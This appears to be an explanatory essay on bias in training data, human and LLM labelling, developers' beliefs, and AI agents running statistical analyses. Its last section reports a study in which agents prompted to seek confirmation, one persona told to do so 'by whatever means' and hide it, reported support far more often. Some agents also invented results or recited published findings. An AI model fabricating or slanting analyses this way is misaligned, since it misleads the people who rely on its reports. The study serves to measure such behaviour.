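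African American Language made up at most 0.18% of the documents in any of the collections. The share was highest in a collection with relatively little filtering and lowest, at 0.0009%, in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational text. These figures may be too high, because native speakers who checked some of the documents that the classifier had picked out found no features of the dialect in more than half. Many were lists of search terms or the names of musicians.

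To test whether filters contributed to the shortage, the researchers ran 16 automated filters on pages in both varieties. Some filters assessed quality, while others detected English or toxic language. Thirteen gave White Mainstream English higher average scores, which made them more likely to keep it. But the White Mainstream English pages were about one and a half times as long and may have covered different subjects, so dialect might not explain the whole gap.

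Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions were filters that used Wikipedia as a reference, even though Wikipedia contains mostly White Mainstream English. Developers evidently can't predict how a filter will treat a dialect just by looking at the reference texts, so they have to run it on samples of that dialect.

Dropping the filters would not be enough to represent the dialect well. One collection, C4, excludes any page that contains a word on a list of banned terms. This reduced the share of African American Language from 0.11% to 0.07% but also removed many offensive pages. The native speakers still judged that about a quarter of the remaining pages in the dialect reinforced stereotypes. They thought 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, and some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. Most filters were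 more likely to keep transcripts of real conversations than song lyrics or tweets, but few such transcripts are available online. Deas and colleagues therefore suspect the sources of text matter more than the filters.

### Training without a filter

Some developers may soon have a reason other than fairness to stop filtering their training data. Mohri and colleagues made five filtered versions of a Common Crawl sample containing 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained models of different sizes on the original and on each version, often repeating the same text many times. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text. But models with at least 330 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, eventually did best on the unfiltered text. Some improved when the researchers added pages with the words in random order.

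For the whole archive, the researchers project that unfiltered text will overtake one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ calculations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. They expect filtering to remain important when computing power is limited. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) supports this for German, where repeated training on a small, strictly filtered collection beat a single pass through a larger one. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that filters are mainly useful for removing bad text and that developers shouldn't try to reduce a collection to a tiny "golden" set.

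Training on unfiltered data might help speakers of African American Language, because it would keep more of their writing. But Mohri and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text from three collections and performed on some general benchmarks, not how results differed by dialect or social group. Two of the collections were C4 and FineWeb-Edu, in which Deas and colleagues found almost no African American Language.

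An average over such collections can hide a large change for a small group. Suppose a model's prediction error on African American Language doubled from 3 to 6 and its error on everything else stayed the same. If the dialect made up 0.07% of the text, the average error would rise by only 3 × 0.0007, or about 0.002. A large improvement would be just as hard to see.

### One label, several definitions

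Many projects need people to read each example and label it, for instance as hateful or harmless. As Ziems and colleagues note, these labellers often don't decide which values their labels should reflect. A manager or client makes that decision, usually through written instructions. If the instructions ask labellers to identify "biased" articles, the definition of bias can affect the labels as much as the articles do.

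Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, tested this in an experiment with preregistered hypotheses. Each of 354 Americans read six news articles from a set of 300 and rated them for linguistic, gender, political and context bias. For each kind of bias, the researchers took three concepts from earlier research and wrote a short and a long definition of each, making 24 definitions. Linguistic bias, for example, could mean slanted word choice, grammar that obscures who did what, or demeaning labels. Each participant saw one randomly chosen definition of each kind of bias and rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly they agreed that the article contained it.

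On average, people rated linguistic bias at about 3.8 when the definition was about word choice, 3.4 when it was about grammar and 3.0 when it was about demeaning labels. The length of the definition made almost no difference. Writing longer instructions may therefore do little to improve poor labels if the instructions describe the wrong concept.

The researchers also gave all 300 articles and 24 definitions to four language models. The table gives the largest difference in average rating between any two concepts.

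| Who rated the articles | Linguistic bias | Gender bias | Political bias | Context bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

The models shifted more than the people in 15 of the 16 comparisons, usually by 1.3 to 4 times as much. The exception was gender bias with Llama, which found almost none under any definition. Wessel and colleagues suggest that people bring a general idea of bias to the task, whereas models follow the wording more literally. This helps if the developer has chosen the right definition. Otherwise, the model will apply the wrong one to every article, and the developer will not be able to tell from its confidence ratings, which hardly varied.

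The choice of concept had a modest effect on people's ratings, accounting for about 4% of the variation for linguistic bias and about 1% or less for the other kinds. But for three of the four kinds, it mattered most for borderline articles, which are the hardest to classify. The choice also matters when developers combine datasets. An earlier review found that most of 115 datasets on media bias used varying and often unstated definitions, so two collections of "biased" articles may measure different things.

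### Language models as labellers

When developers use a language model to label data, rewording the prompt can also change the labels, even if the meaning is supposed to stay the same. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded one prompt in several ways while trying to preserve its meaning. Reordering the clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other versions, but replacing words with synonyms made little difference. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) also found that equivalent prompts can give different labels, especially when the task calls for interpretation. Wessel and colleagues think that the choice of concept probably matters more than phrasing, but their experiment didn't compare the two directly.

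Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tried to correct models' errors with better prompts, using three small open models and six sets of already labelled tweets. He gave each model the plain task, then added a message about safety and fairness, then told it to act as a mechanical labelling function, and finally let it reason before answering. The table compares the first two prompts on two of the tasks.

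| Share of tweets labelled | Existing labels | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against abortion, plain prompt | 67.5% | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Against abortion, safety message | 67.5% | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Hate speech, plain prompt | 43.0% | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% |
| Hate speech, safety message | 43.0% | 40.4% | 70.0% | 68.6% |

All three models found far too little opposition to abortion, and two found far too much hate speech. None of the four prompts fixed both problems. Letting Mistral reason first helped most with abortion, but Mistral still put opposition at only 53.9%. A researcher who used these labels to study public opinion could conclude that tweets that mostly opposed abortion were evenly divided.

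Zephyr estimated the overall rate of hate speech accurately, but only because its labelling errors cancelled out. Of the 500 tweets in the test, 215 were hateful and 285 weren't. Zephyr missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, which is about 68 tweets in each case. If the missed tweets mostly attacked one group and the wrongly flagged tweets were mostly written by another, a classifier trained on these labels could treat both groups badly.

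Kotte tested models with only about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. He also treated the existing labels as correct, although people can reasonably disagree about what counts as hate speech. His results are still a good reason to check a sample of labels one by one before using a model to label a whole dataset.

### Labellers who see an AI's answer first

Many teams compromise by having a model suggest labels and asking people to check them, but those people may anchor on the model's answer.

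Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied the effect with 410 paid labellers. Their main task used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt. They could choose any of 20 themes, such as mistrust or the influence of family and friends. Some labellers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's as text, as text with a note that they came from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen. The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the labellers also chose, by how many of the five had to agree.

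| Votes required | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The suggestions didn't save time, but labellers who saw them felt more confident. The suggestions also changed what a reader would learn from the conversations. With text suggestions, labellers found 19 excerpts in which people said they based their decisions on data, compared with only 4 without any suggestions.

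The effect on the model's measured quality was just as large. The researchers scored GPT-4 with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that people also gave with the share of people's labels that the model also gave. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against labels people had made independently and 0.79 against labels made by people who had seen the model's suggestions. A developer who saw only the second score would greatly overestimate how well the model matched independent human judgement.

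Some of the labellers who changed their minds may have been right to do so. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), one person labelled 40 public comments, then looked at labels from four language models and revised 21 of the original labels. Twelve of the revisions moved towards an interpretation that a model had already given, and the other nine introduced new interpretations. In one case, the person decided that the first label had been too narrow. This is only one labeller, but the result suggests that seeing suggested labels can lead people to reconsider as well as to copy. Subjective tasks have no agreed answer to check against, so it is hard to tell which of the two has happened.

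A task with correct answers avoids that difficulty. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as AI suggestions but had prepared them by hand, so they knew which were wrong. People caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which emissions to count, where checking required understanding the definition.

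Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, including fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. A bonus for the best performers made no clear difference, and neither did showing people three wrong suggestions at the start. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. But the researchers didn't assign these attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them.

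A team can still use the model's suggestions to label its training data, provided that other people label the test data without seeing the model's suggestions. Otherwise, the team will partly be testing the model against its own answers.

### Why labellers disagree

Schroeder and colleagues' results also show why agreement among labellers doesn't guarantee good labels. Labellers who see the same suggestion may agree because they all copied it. Disagreement can be more informative, but only if developers find out what caused it.

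Suppose the furniture chain wants a model to detect rude messages from its customer service staff. Five people label the message "Read the returns policy." Three call it rude and two don't. Perhaps the three think that "rude" includes being curt, and the two think it means insulting someone. In that case the instruction was vague, and all five may agree once the chain explains that curtness counts. But perhaps all five already knew this, and the two don't find the message curt. A longer definition won't settle that disagreement. The chain has to decide whose reaction it cares about, and that should probably be its customers'.

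Studies of labelling seldom separate the two causes cleanly. Wessel and colleagues had two to four people rate some of the articles under the same definition. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.56 for political bias but only 0.11 for gender bias, so the raters disagreed a lot even with a shared definition. Some of the disagreement may have come from different views, and some from carelessness or a passing mood. The researchers couldn't tell, because nobody rated the same article twice.

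The native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues provide a clearer case. All three had studied linguistics or computational linguistics. On a similar scale, their agreement was 0.75 on whether a text had features of African American Language and 0.62 on whether a native speaker had probably written it. But it was only 0.19 on whether the text was appropriate for a language model to generate, and about zero on whether it reinforced stereotypes. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, given how well they agreed on the first two questions. The researchers attribute the disagreement to personal perspectives, which seems plausible, although "appropriate" is also vague, since a text that is fine in a short story may be wrong for a bank's chatbot.

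To find out why labellers disagree, developers can first ask them how they understood the instruction, clarify it, and have them label the same examples again. Any disagreement that disappears probably came from the wording. Developers can then have each person label a few examples twice to see how consistent they are. People who are consistent but still disagree with one another probably hold different views, especially if the split follows age, background or experience.

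Most teams take a majority vote instead, which hides why the labellers disagreed. The three-to-two vote on the chain's message becomes the label "rude", whether the labellers misunderstood the instruction or had different views. The model learns from that label as it would from a unanimous one.

A majority vote can also erase the view of a whole group. Suppose a fifth of the chain's customers belong to a group in which 90% find a certain message rude, compared with 15% of everyone else. Overall, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15%, or 30%, of customers find it rude. If the chain picks five customers at random as labellers, the chance that at least three call the message rude is

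10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16.

The label will therefore be "not rude" 84% of the time, although nearly everyone in the group objects to the message. Hiring more labellers makes this worse, because a larger sample is more likely to reproduce the majority's view. Requiring only one vote in five would raise the chance of the label "rude" from 16% to 83%.

Developers can avoid forcing a single answer by training the model to predict the share of people who would find a message rude. This preserves the disagreement, but unless the instruction is clear, the share will mix misunderstandings with real objections. The share also doesn't show who objects. To find that out, the chain has to keep each vote, along with relevant facts about the voter and the instructions they received.

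## Whether developers' beliefs and thinking habits change the model

Labellers' opinions enter a model directly because it learns from their labels. Developers' opinions would have to enter through their decisions about the target, inputs, data and method. Many people assume that this happens all the time, and that prejudiced developers therefore make prejudiced models. Researchers can test this by giving the same task to many developers with different beliefs and comparing the models they build.

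### One task for 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) studied about 400 machine learning engineers in *Biased Programmers?*. Roughly four-fifths were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university and had 1.2 years of work experience on average. The rest were freelancers with almost four years. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of biographical facts found on a job application, using data from an international survey of adult skills. Each program then predicted scores for 20,000 people outside the training data, which made 8.2 million predictions in all.

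The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups.

| Group | Training data | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrepresentative | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Unrepresentative | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Guidance | Unrepresentative | The same reminder, plus a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples |

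When they registered the experiment for *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) called the unrepresentative data a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. Such a sample can mislead even an unprejudiced engineer. Suppose women and men both average 260 points in the population, but the women in the sample average 240. A model that fits the sample perfectly will underrate women by 20 points.

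The researchers could measure bias in two ways. They knew everyone's real test score, so they could check whether a model's predictions for women were too low. They also ran each model on pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender, much as the journalists did with Rotterdam's welfare model. The real scores matter because comparing pairs can't detect bias that works through a proxy for gender, such as occupation.

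Most of the bias came from the training data. Engineers with representative data built less biased models, and a third of that improvement came from the engineers' behaviour, because they worked longer on their programs and responded more to incentives. These incentives were also varied at random, for instance by changing the accuracy that students needed to pass. The researchers explain the extra effort by arguing that an additional hour of work achieves more when the data are good.

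The engineers' gender and minority status made no detectable difference to how biased their models were. The engineers also took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise used to estimate how strongly someone links men with careers and women with family. Those with weaker associations did not write less biased code.

The experiment detected no difference, but it could have missed a modest one. Only 29% of the engineers were women, or about 29 in each of the four groups, and only about 5% were Black or Latino. The four-page summary of the experiment gives no margins of error for these comparisons. Psychologists also disagree about how well the implicit association test predicts what people do. Still, if prejudice were the main source of bias in models like these, some trace of it should have appeared.

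### Mixed teams, reminders and guidance

Engineers of the same gender tended to make the same mistakes. In the experiment, two men's prediction errors were more likely to be correlated than a man's and a woman's, so averaging two men's models removed less of the error than averaging a man's model with a woman's. The technology news site VentureBeat misread this result and had to correct both the headline and the text of its report. The original headline apparently said that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias.

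The arithmetic is simple. If two models have errors of the same variance, σ², and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2.

Suppose a typical error is 10 points, so that σ² is 100. If ρ is 0.8, the average of the two models has a variance of 90 and a typical error of about 9.5 points. If ρ is 0.2, the variance is 60 and the typical error about 7.7 points. (These correlations are invented for illustration.)

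This is a good argument for mixed teams, but it differs from the usual one, that women or members of minorities will notice bias that others miss. It is also limited, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between models. If every engineer's model underrates women by 20 points because of the sample, the average will too. And a manager who wants models with different errors doesn't have to use gender as a stand-in, because she can run the models on the same cases and calculate the correlation between their errors.

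The simple reminder made the models more accurate, though mainly by reducing variance rather than bias. Suppose three women each have a true score of 260, and an engineer's model predicts 220, 240 and 260. On average the predictions are 20 points too low, and their mean squared error is 667. If a more careful version predicts 235, 240 and 245, the mean squared error falls to 417, but the predictions are still 20 points too low on average. A reminder about bias may simply make people take more care, which is useful but doesn't stop their models from underrating women.

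Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias. Most engineers didn't follow it, however, and Cowgill and colleagues found that these engineers' models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The success of those who understood the guidance can't be credited entirely to it, because the researchers chose at random who received it but not who understood it, and engineers who could follow it may have been better at the task anyway.

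### Decisions the engineers didn't make

The experiment covers only the last part of a developer's work. The researchers had already chosen the question, the target, the available inputs and the training data. The target was a standardised test score, which leaves little room for opinion, and the labels weren't selective. Engineers couldn't define "good at maths" as a teacher's rating, or decide that the company should look for "potential" instead.

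The engineers also had a good reason to avoid bias. Their grades and bonuses depended on accuracy for a representative group of people, so underrating women lowered both. The furniture chain has no such group to test against, because it has sales figures only for people it has hired. Prejudice could easily have more effect where nobody will check the result against the truth.

Biased data and biased programmers are also harder to separate in an ordinary project. In this study, the researchers supplied the skewed sample. A developer or manager often picks the sample at work, and may pick a skewed one because its patterns look right to her. The model would then learn its bias from data that she had helped to skew.

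Other evidence does suggest that beliefs matter when people have more freedom, including the educational software that Huff and Cooper studied and the risk criteria that staff chose at DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency. But DUO is a single case, with no comparison agency whose staff held different beliefs.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) studied an even earlier decision, whether to use a model at all. They randomly showed business decision-makers different arguments about the fairness of AI. Managers who read that algorithmic bias was inescapable tended to abandon AI and have people review cases by hand, even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities. Arguments that compared AI with existing practice had the opposite effect. These managers' beliefs were about algorithms rather than a group of people, but the experiment shows that a belief can change a decision that won't be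 checked when the model is tested later. It also shows that concern about fairness can lead managers to choose the process with larger disparities.

### Forking paths

Developers' beliefs can influence the result most when several choices are defensible and lead to different answers. Suppose the furniture chain wants to know whether people with long commutes are more likely to leave within a year. It has records for 200 employees with long commutes, of whom 50 left, and 200 with short commutes, of whom 60 left. Those who left include students going to university, 5 with long commutes and 25 with short ones, since students often take a job near home.

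| Share who "left" | Long commute | Short commute |
|---|---|---|
| Students going to university count as leavers | 25% | 30% |
| Students going to university count as stayers | 22.5% | 17.5% |

Both definitions are reasonable, but long commuters look more loyal under the first and less loyal under the second. An analyst who believes that long commutes wear people out might try the first definition, find the result odd, look for an explanation and discover the students. She would then switch to the second definition, see what she expected, and stop. An analyst with the opposite belief would have stopped after the first. Neither analyst has been dishonest, and each could justify her definition.

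The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths, after a story by Jorge Luis Borges. Ten yes/no choices give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, specifications, and an analyst usually reports only a few of them. The problem arises even if she never tried the others, as long as she would have chosen differently if the data had looked different.

The Loop's *Assessing the degree and drivers of sensitivity in political science* compared how different research choices affected results in studies of democratisation, public services in China and trust in European institutions. The choice of control variables, which researchers add to rule out other explanations, mattered less than which countries and periods they included and how they defined the outcome. Researchers often choose the sample and outcome early and treat those choices as background. These correspond roughly to a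 developer's choice of training data and target.

### Seventy-one teams and one question about immigration

In 2018, a group of social scientists invited colleagues to join an experiment on how researchers' choices of analysis affect their results. Teams of up to three researchers received the same data and were asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Each team first reproduced an earlier study of 17 European countries that had found no effect. They then extended it as they saw fit, using surveys from 1985 to 2016 and updated immigration figures. Others have since put the same question to AI agents.

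In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) analysed 1,253 statistical models from 71 teams with 158 members. Each model estimated how much support for social programmes changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Most estimates were close to zero, but a tenth were falls of about 7 points or more, and another tenth were rises of about 5 points or more.

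Before they saw the data, the researchers rated their views on immigration laws from 0 (tougher) to 6 (more relaxed). Nearly half chose 5 or 6, fewer than 8% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. Borjas and Breznau called a team pro-immigration if more than half its members chose 5 or 6. Because so few people favoured tougher laws, they called a team anti-immigration if even one member chose 1 or 2. The table gives each kind of team's average estimate, in percentage points of support. It also gives the average score that other participants gave the teams' research designs without knowing who had proposed them or what results they had produced.

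| Teams | Number | Average estimate | Average score for design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | +1.4 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.8 | 0.35 |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −1.9 | 0.03 |

The gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was therefore 3.3 points. It grew to 8.5 points (p = 0.008) once Borjas and Breznau had adjusted for the teams' size, experience, statistical skill and academic disciplines. They traced about two-thirds of the adjusted gap to combinations of five choices:

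- whether to merge the questions about different social programmes into one outcome
- whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants in a country or by the number arriving
- whether to use a statistical method that allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

No single choice explained much, but only anti-immigration teams used the combinations of choices that gave the lowest estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the highest.

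The experiment's organisers, who included Breznau, had earlier reported that researchers' characteristics barely explained the results. Borjas and Breznau argue that the earlier analysis hid the effect by adjusting for the teams' choices of method. Suppose researchers with a certain belief prefer a method that produces the answer they favour. If an analyst compares only teams that used the same method, the belief will seem to make no difference, even though it led them to choose that method. This is a sound point about how to test for such an effect, whether or not there was one here.

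### Four disputed teams

Later in 2026, Auspurg and Brüderl's *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* reproduced the published figures but concluded that the effect was an artefact. Their main objection was to the adjustment for academic disciplines.

Borjas and Breznau had sorted teams into categories by the disciplines of their members, and let the estimates in each category be higher or lower by some amount, δ. Leaving out the other adjustments, a team's estimate is

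estimate = α × ideology + δ + error,

where α is the effect of ideology. This works if a category contains several teams with different views. If it contains only one, δ can take whatever value makes the equation fit that team. Suppose a lone team has an ideology score of 1 and an average estimate of 5. The equation fits it just as well with α = 0 and δ = 5 as with α = 3 and δ = 2, so the team contributes nothing to the calculation of α.

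According to Auspurg and Brüderl, this effectively excluded four teams with 80 estimates, all of which contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When they recoded the disciplines to include these teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they defined the outcome and weighted the estimates as the organisers' earlier paper had.

Critics quoted in the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* also objected that the association between researchers' views on immigration and their estimates was close to zero until Borjas and Breznau adjusted for disciplines. Adjustments more often shrink an association than create one, though they can reveal a real effect. If sociologists were both more favourable to immigration and more likely to use methods that gave low estimates, a comparison of all teams would hide an effect that a comparison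 among sociologists would reveal. Borjas and Breznau did point out that disciplines differ in both methods and political views, but their critics replied that they had not explained why these differences should hide the effect rather than exaggerate it.

In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) answered that the claim of a "coding error" was false and that nothing in the reanalysis required them to correct their conclusions. They also noted that they had acknowledged their small sample from the start.

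How much the result depends on those four teams matters more than whether "error" is the right word. Sorting teams by discipline is a legitimate choice, and the method is known to drop categories with only one team. But nobody should rely on an effect that appears when four of 71 teams are left out and disappears when they are included. The experiment can't show that ideology has no effect either, since it included only nine anti-immigration teams and some researchers may have hidden unpopular views.

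Both sides also tried many specifications, with opposite results. Borjas and Breznau found a significant effect in 88% of 883 models, using a lenient standard (p < 0.10). Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant effect in 81 of 84 models. The dispute is itself a case of forking paths, because such counts depend on which choices the analyst varies and which she holds fixed, so a majority of models doesn't show which side is right.

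Competent teams reached very different answers from the same data and question. That finding comes from social science, where researchers use regression to estimate how one thing affects another, and none of the teams trained a model to make decisions about people. Unlike these teams, machine learning developers can test their predictions on new cases and discard a method that predicts badly. But such tests can miss mistakes in the choice of outcome or sample. Of the five choices that mattered most, one concerned the outcome, two the selection of data and one an input.

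### Checking the results that look wrong

The analyst recoded the students because the first result surprised her. *There must be an error here!* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) tested whether people check surprising results more carefully. Its subjects were 1,036 candidates for research jobs at the World Bank, who had to analyse data from an imaginary trial of a teaching programme.

The candidates first read about six real trials of similar programmes, all with positive effects, and nearly nine in ten then predicted an effect in the same range. The programme's true effect was about zero, but the data recorded missing test scores as 99, as the accompanying notes explained, and anyone who treated 99 as a real score got the wrong answer. Each candidate analysed two states. For half the candidates, the mistake made the programme look helpful in the first state and harmful in the second, and for the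 other half the order was reversed.

The main analysis covered 788 candidates who had shown that they could run a regression. When the mistake in the first state produced the expected, positive result, 7.8% of them caught it. The researchers' best estimate is that an unexpected result raised this share by 1.4 percentage points, or almost a fifth.

The evidence for the increase is borderline (p = 0.051). The researchers' planned comparison used only the first state and gave a difference of 1.0 point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.61). The result became more precise when they added people who had missed the mistake in the first state and caught it in the second. They openly say that they thought of this comparison afterwards, and their reasons are good, but adding an analysis late makes it easier to mistake chance for a real effect.

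Even taken at face value, the effect is small compared with how often people missed the mistake. Of 1,000 such analysts, 922 would miss it when the result looked right and 908 when it looked wrong. More skilled candidates caught it more often, but there was no sign that their expectations affected them less.

The same habit could affect a model. A developer who expected young welfare recipients to break the rules more often might not question high scores for them, even if, as in Rotterdam, the training data contained only 52 examples of young people. She might have checked the sample if the scores had been low. In this way, her belief could influence the model without her deliberately acting on it. The experiment suggests that this is possible, and that carelessness may do more damage.

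### Watching programmers at work

In *Cognitive Biases in Software Development* (2022), Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues looked for biases in everyday programming by watching ten developers at an American start-up work and think aloud for up to an hour each. One developer needed part of a dataset but didn't know how to use the query tool. He decided it would be easiest to collect the data himself, spent 18 minutes on it, and then decided to learn the tool after all. The researchers classed his first decision as a bias towards convenience.

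The researchers divided the sessions into 2,084 actions and linked 46% of them to at least one cognitive bias. The paper's abstract says about 70%, but that matches the share of reversed actions that involved a bias, meaning actions the developer later had to undo, redo or discard. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) repeated the analysis with developers who used AI assistants.

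| | Without AI assistants | With AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Actions observed | 2,084 | 2,013 |
| Actions linked to a bias | 45.7% | 47.1% |
| Biased actions later reversed | 79.6% | 27.1% |
| Other actions later reversed | 30.5% | 23.3% |

Biased actions were about as common in both studies, but their link with reversals was strong in the first and not statistically significant in the second. The assistants may have prevented or repaired some of the damage, or developers may have undone fewer mistakes because they noticed fewer. Developers reverse an action only when they notice a problem, so a poor suggestion that they accept and never revisit counts as a success. The two studies also involved different people and tasks, and the figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

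The link in the first study may be weaker than it appears. The researchers identified biases from recordings of what developers said and did, and it is easier to call a choice biased after seeing it fail. If the developer's hand-made collection had worked in two minutes, making it might have looked like good judgement.

These biases mostly waste time. None of the examples concerned a belief about a group of people, and losing 18 minutes doesn't make a program unfair. The habits could matter more in machine learning, where choosing data for convenience can put one group at a disadvantage. But researchers would have to trace a habit from the developer's work to the model's predictions to show this.

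There is little research on whether developers' beliefs and thinking habits change the model. In *Human Cognitive Bias Mitigation Approaches to Fairness*, Surles, Noteboom and El-Gayar (2025) found 19 studies that fitted their criteria among 2,107 search results. They classified each study by stage of machine learning and by one or more cognitive biases. Most of the studies concerned preparing data and training the model. They found no metrics for the cognitive biases and no clear account of how a human bias turns into a bias in a model. They also warned that attempts to remove bias can reintroduce it.

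The review often labels biases loosely. For example, Surles and colleagues list a method for filling in missing values under availability bias, and the removal of race from a dataset under confirmation bias. Both methods alter data, and neither requires measuring what a developer was thinking. The reviewers accepted only studies that had reduced a bias, not those that just tried to understand one, so their review can't show how often developers' mental shortcuts harm a model, or how often the remedies fail.

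### Intentions and code

Asking developers about their attitudes is easier than examining their models. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, recruited 263 programmers in the United States for an online experiment. The researchers randomly assigned each programmer to read either that people control technology and are responsible for what it does, or that technology develops in ways people can't influence. The programmers then answered questions about whether they intended to correct bias in AI, particularly against marginalised groups. The researchers also measured how far each programmer favoured hierarchy and inequality between groups.

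Programmers who opposed inequality between groups expressed strong intentions to correct bias, whichever text they read. Those more accepting of inequality expressed weaker intentions after reading that people can't influence technology, and much stronger ones after reading that people are responsible. If intentions reliably changed code, this would be evidence that developers' social attitudes affect their models and that a short text can offset the effect.

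But no programmer in the study had to correct anything. Expressing a good intention in a survey is easy, and someone who has just read that programmers are responsible for bias can guess which answer is expected. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, engineers had to write working code. A reminder about bias made their models more accurate but did little to reduce bias, and most engineers who also received instructions for correcting it didn't follow them.

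The two experiments used different texts and different people, so they don't contradict each other. A programmer may sincerely intend to correct bias but lack the skill, the time or a suitable dataset. Researchers could test how much that intention affects a model by asking the same programmers to build one after the survey. They would learn more if they made only a vague request, such as the furniture chain's "good employees", and let the programmers choose the target, inputs and data. They could then check whether programmers who accept inequality between groups choose differently from those who don't, and whether their choices leave the people the models rank any worse off.

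## When AI agents make the modelling choices

It would be expensive to hire hundreds of programmers to work on the same vague request and trace every choice they made. Researchers can run a similar experiment cheaply with AI agents, which are language models connected to tools for writing and running code. Agents also do a growing share of ordinary analysis. According to *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure* (Baker, Cain and colleagues, 2026), researchers in every discipline are handing data analysis to agents that can carry out a complex study from a single prompt. An agent has no career to protect, but the person who writes the prompt may want a particular answer.

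### How an agent carries out an analysis

Suppose a manager at the furniture chain gives an agent the personnel records and types, "Show me that long commutes make people quit." The agent reads the request and looks through the file. It then decides what counts as quitting, which employees to include, what else to adjust for and which statistical method to use. It writes code, runs it and reads the output. If the code fails or the output looks odd, the agent changes something and tries again. Eventually it stops and writes a report.

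The manager's wording can affect the result at several of these steps. Because "quit" is vague, the agent has to decide whether to count students who leave for university. "Show me that" gives the agent a reason to keep trying after an unwelcome result, and to report the most favourable of several results. If the manager replies that the effect looks too small, that reply becomes part of the next prompt. The manager could ask for much the same comparison without indicating a preferred answer by writing "Do people with long commutes leave more often?"

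### Five personas

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) gave agents three hypotheses to test, each with its own dataset. The first was that football referees are more likely to send off dark-skinned players. The second was that AI assistance slows programmers down, which the agents tested with data from a randomised trial. The third was that Americans who watch more national television news hold policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely.

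The agents ran on four language models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each agent had up to an hour to declare the hypothesis supported or not supported. The researchers specified the quantity to estimate but let the agents decide how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for and which method to use. They also varied the prompt to give the agents different roles, or personas.

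| Persona | What the prompt told the agent | Runs excluded as unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | It suspects the hypothesis is false and expects to disprove it | 21% |
| Standard | Nothing about the likely answer | 23% |
| Positive | It is already convinced the hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, by whatever means, without mentioning this in the report | 57% |

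A language model audited the full record of each run, checking that the reported numbers came from code the agent had actually run and assessing the methods. This was necessary because, in early trials, some agents couldn't open the data and invented results, while others reported the published findings of the football study from memory. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

Even among the runs that passed the audit, agents with the strong confirmation-seeking persona concluded that the hypothesis was supported far more often than agents with the negative persona. The gap ranged from 34 percentage points for television news to 66 for the programming trial. Averaged over the four models, the choice of persona changed the rate of support by up to 47 points. The audit had reduced the personas' influence, since their p-values differed more before it removed the unsound runs.

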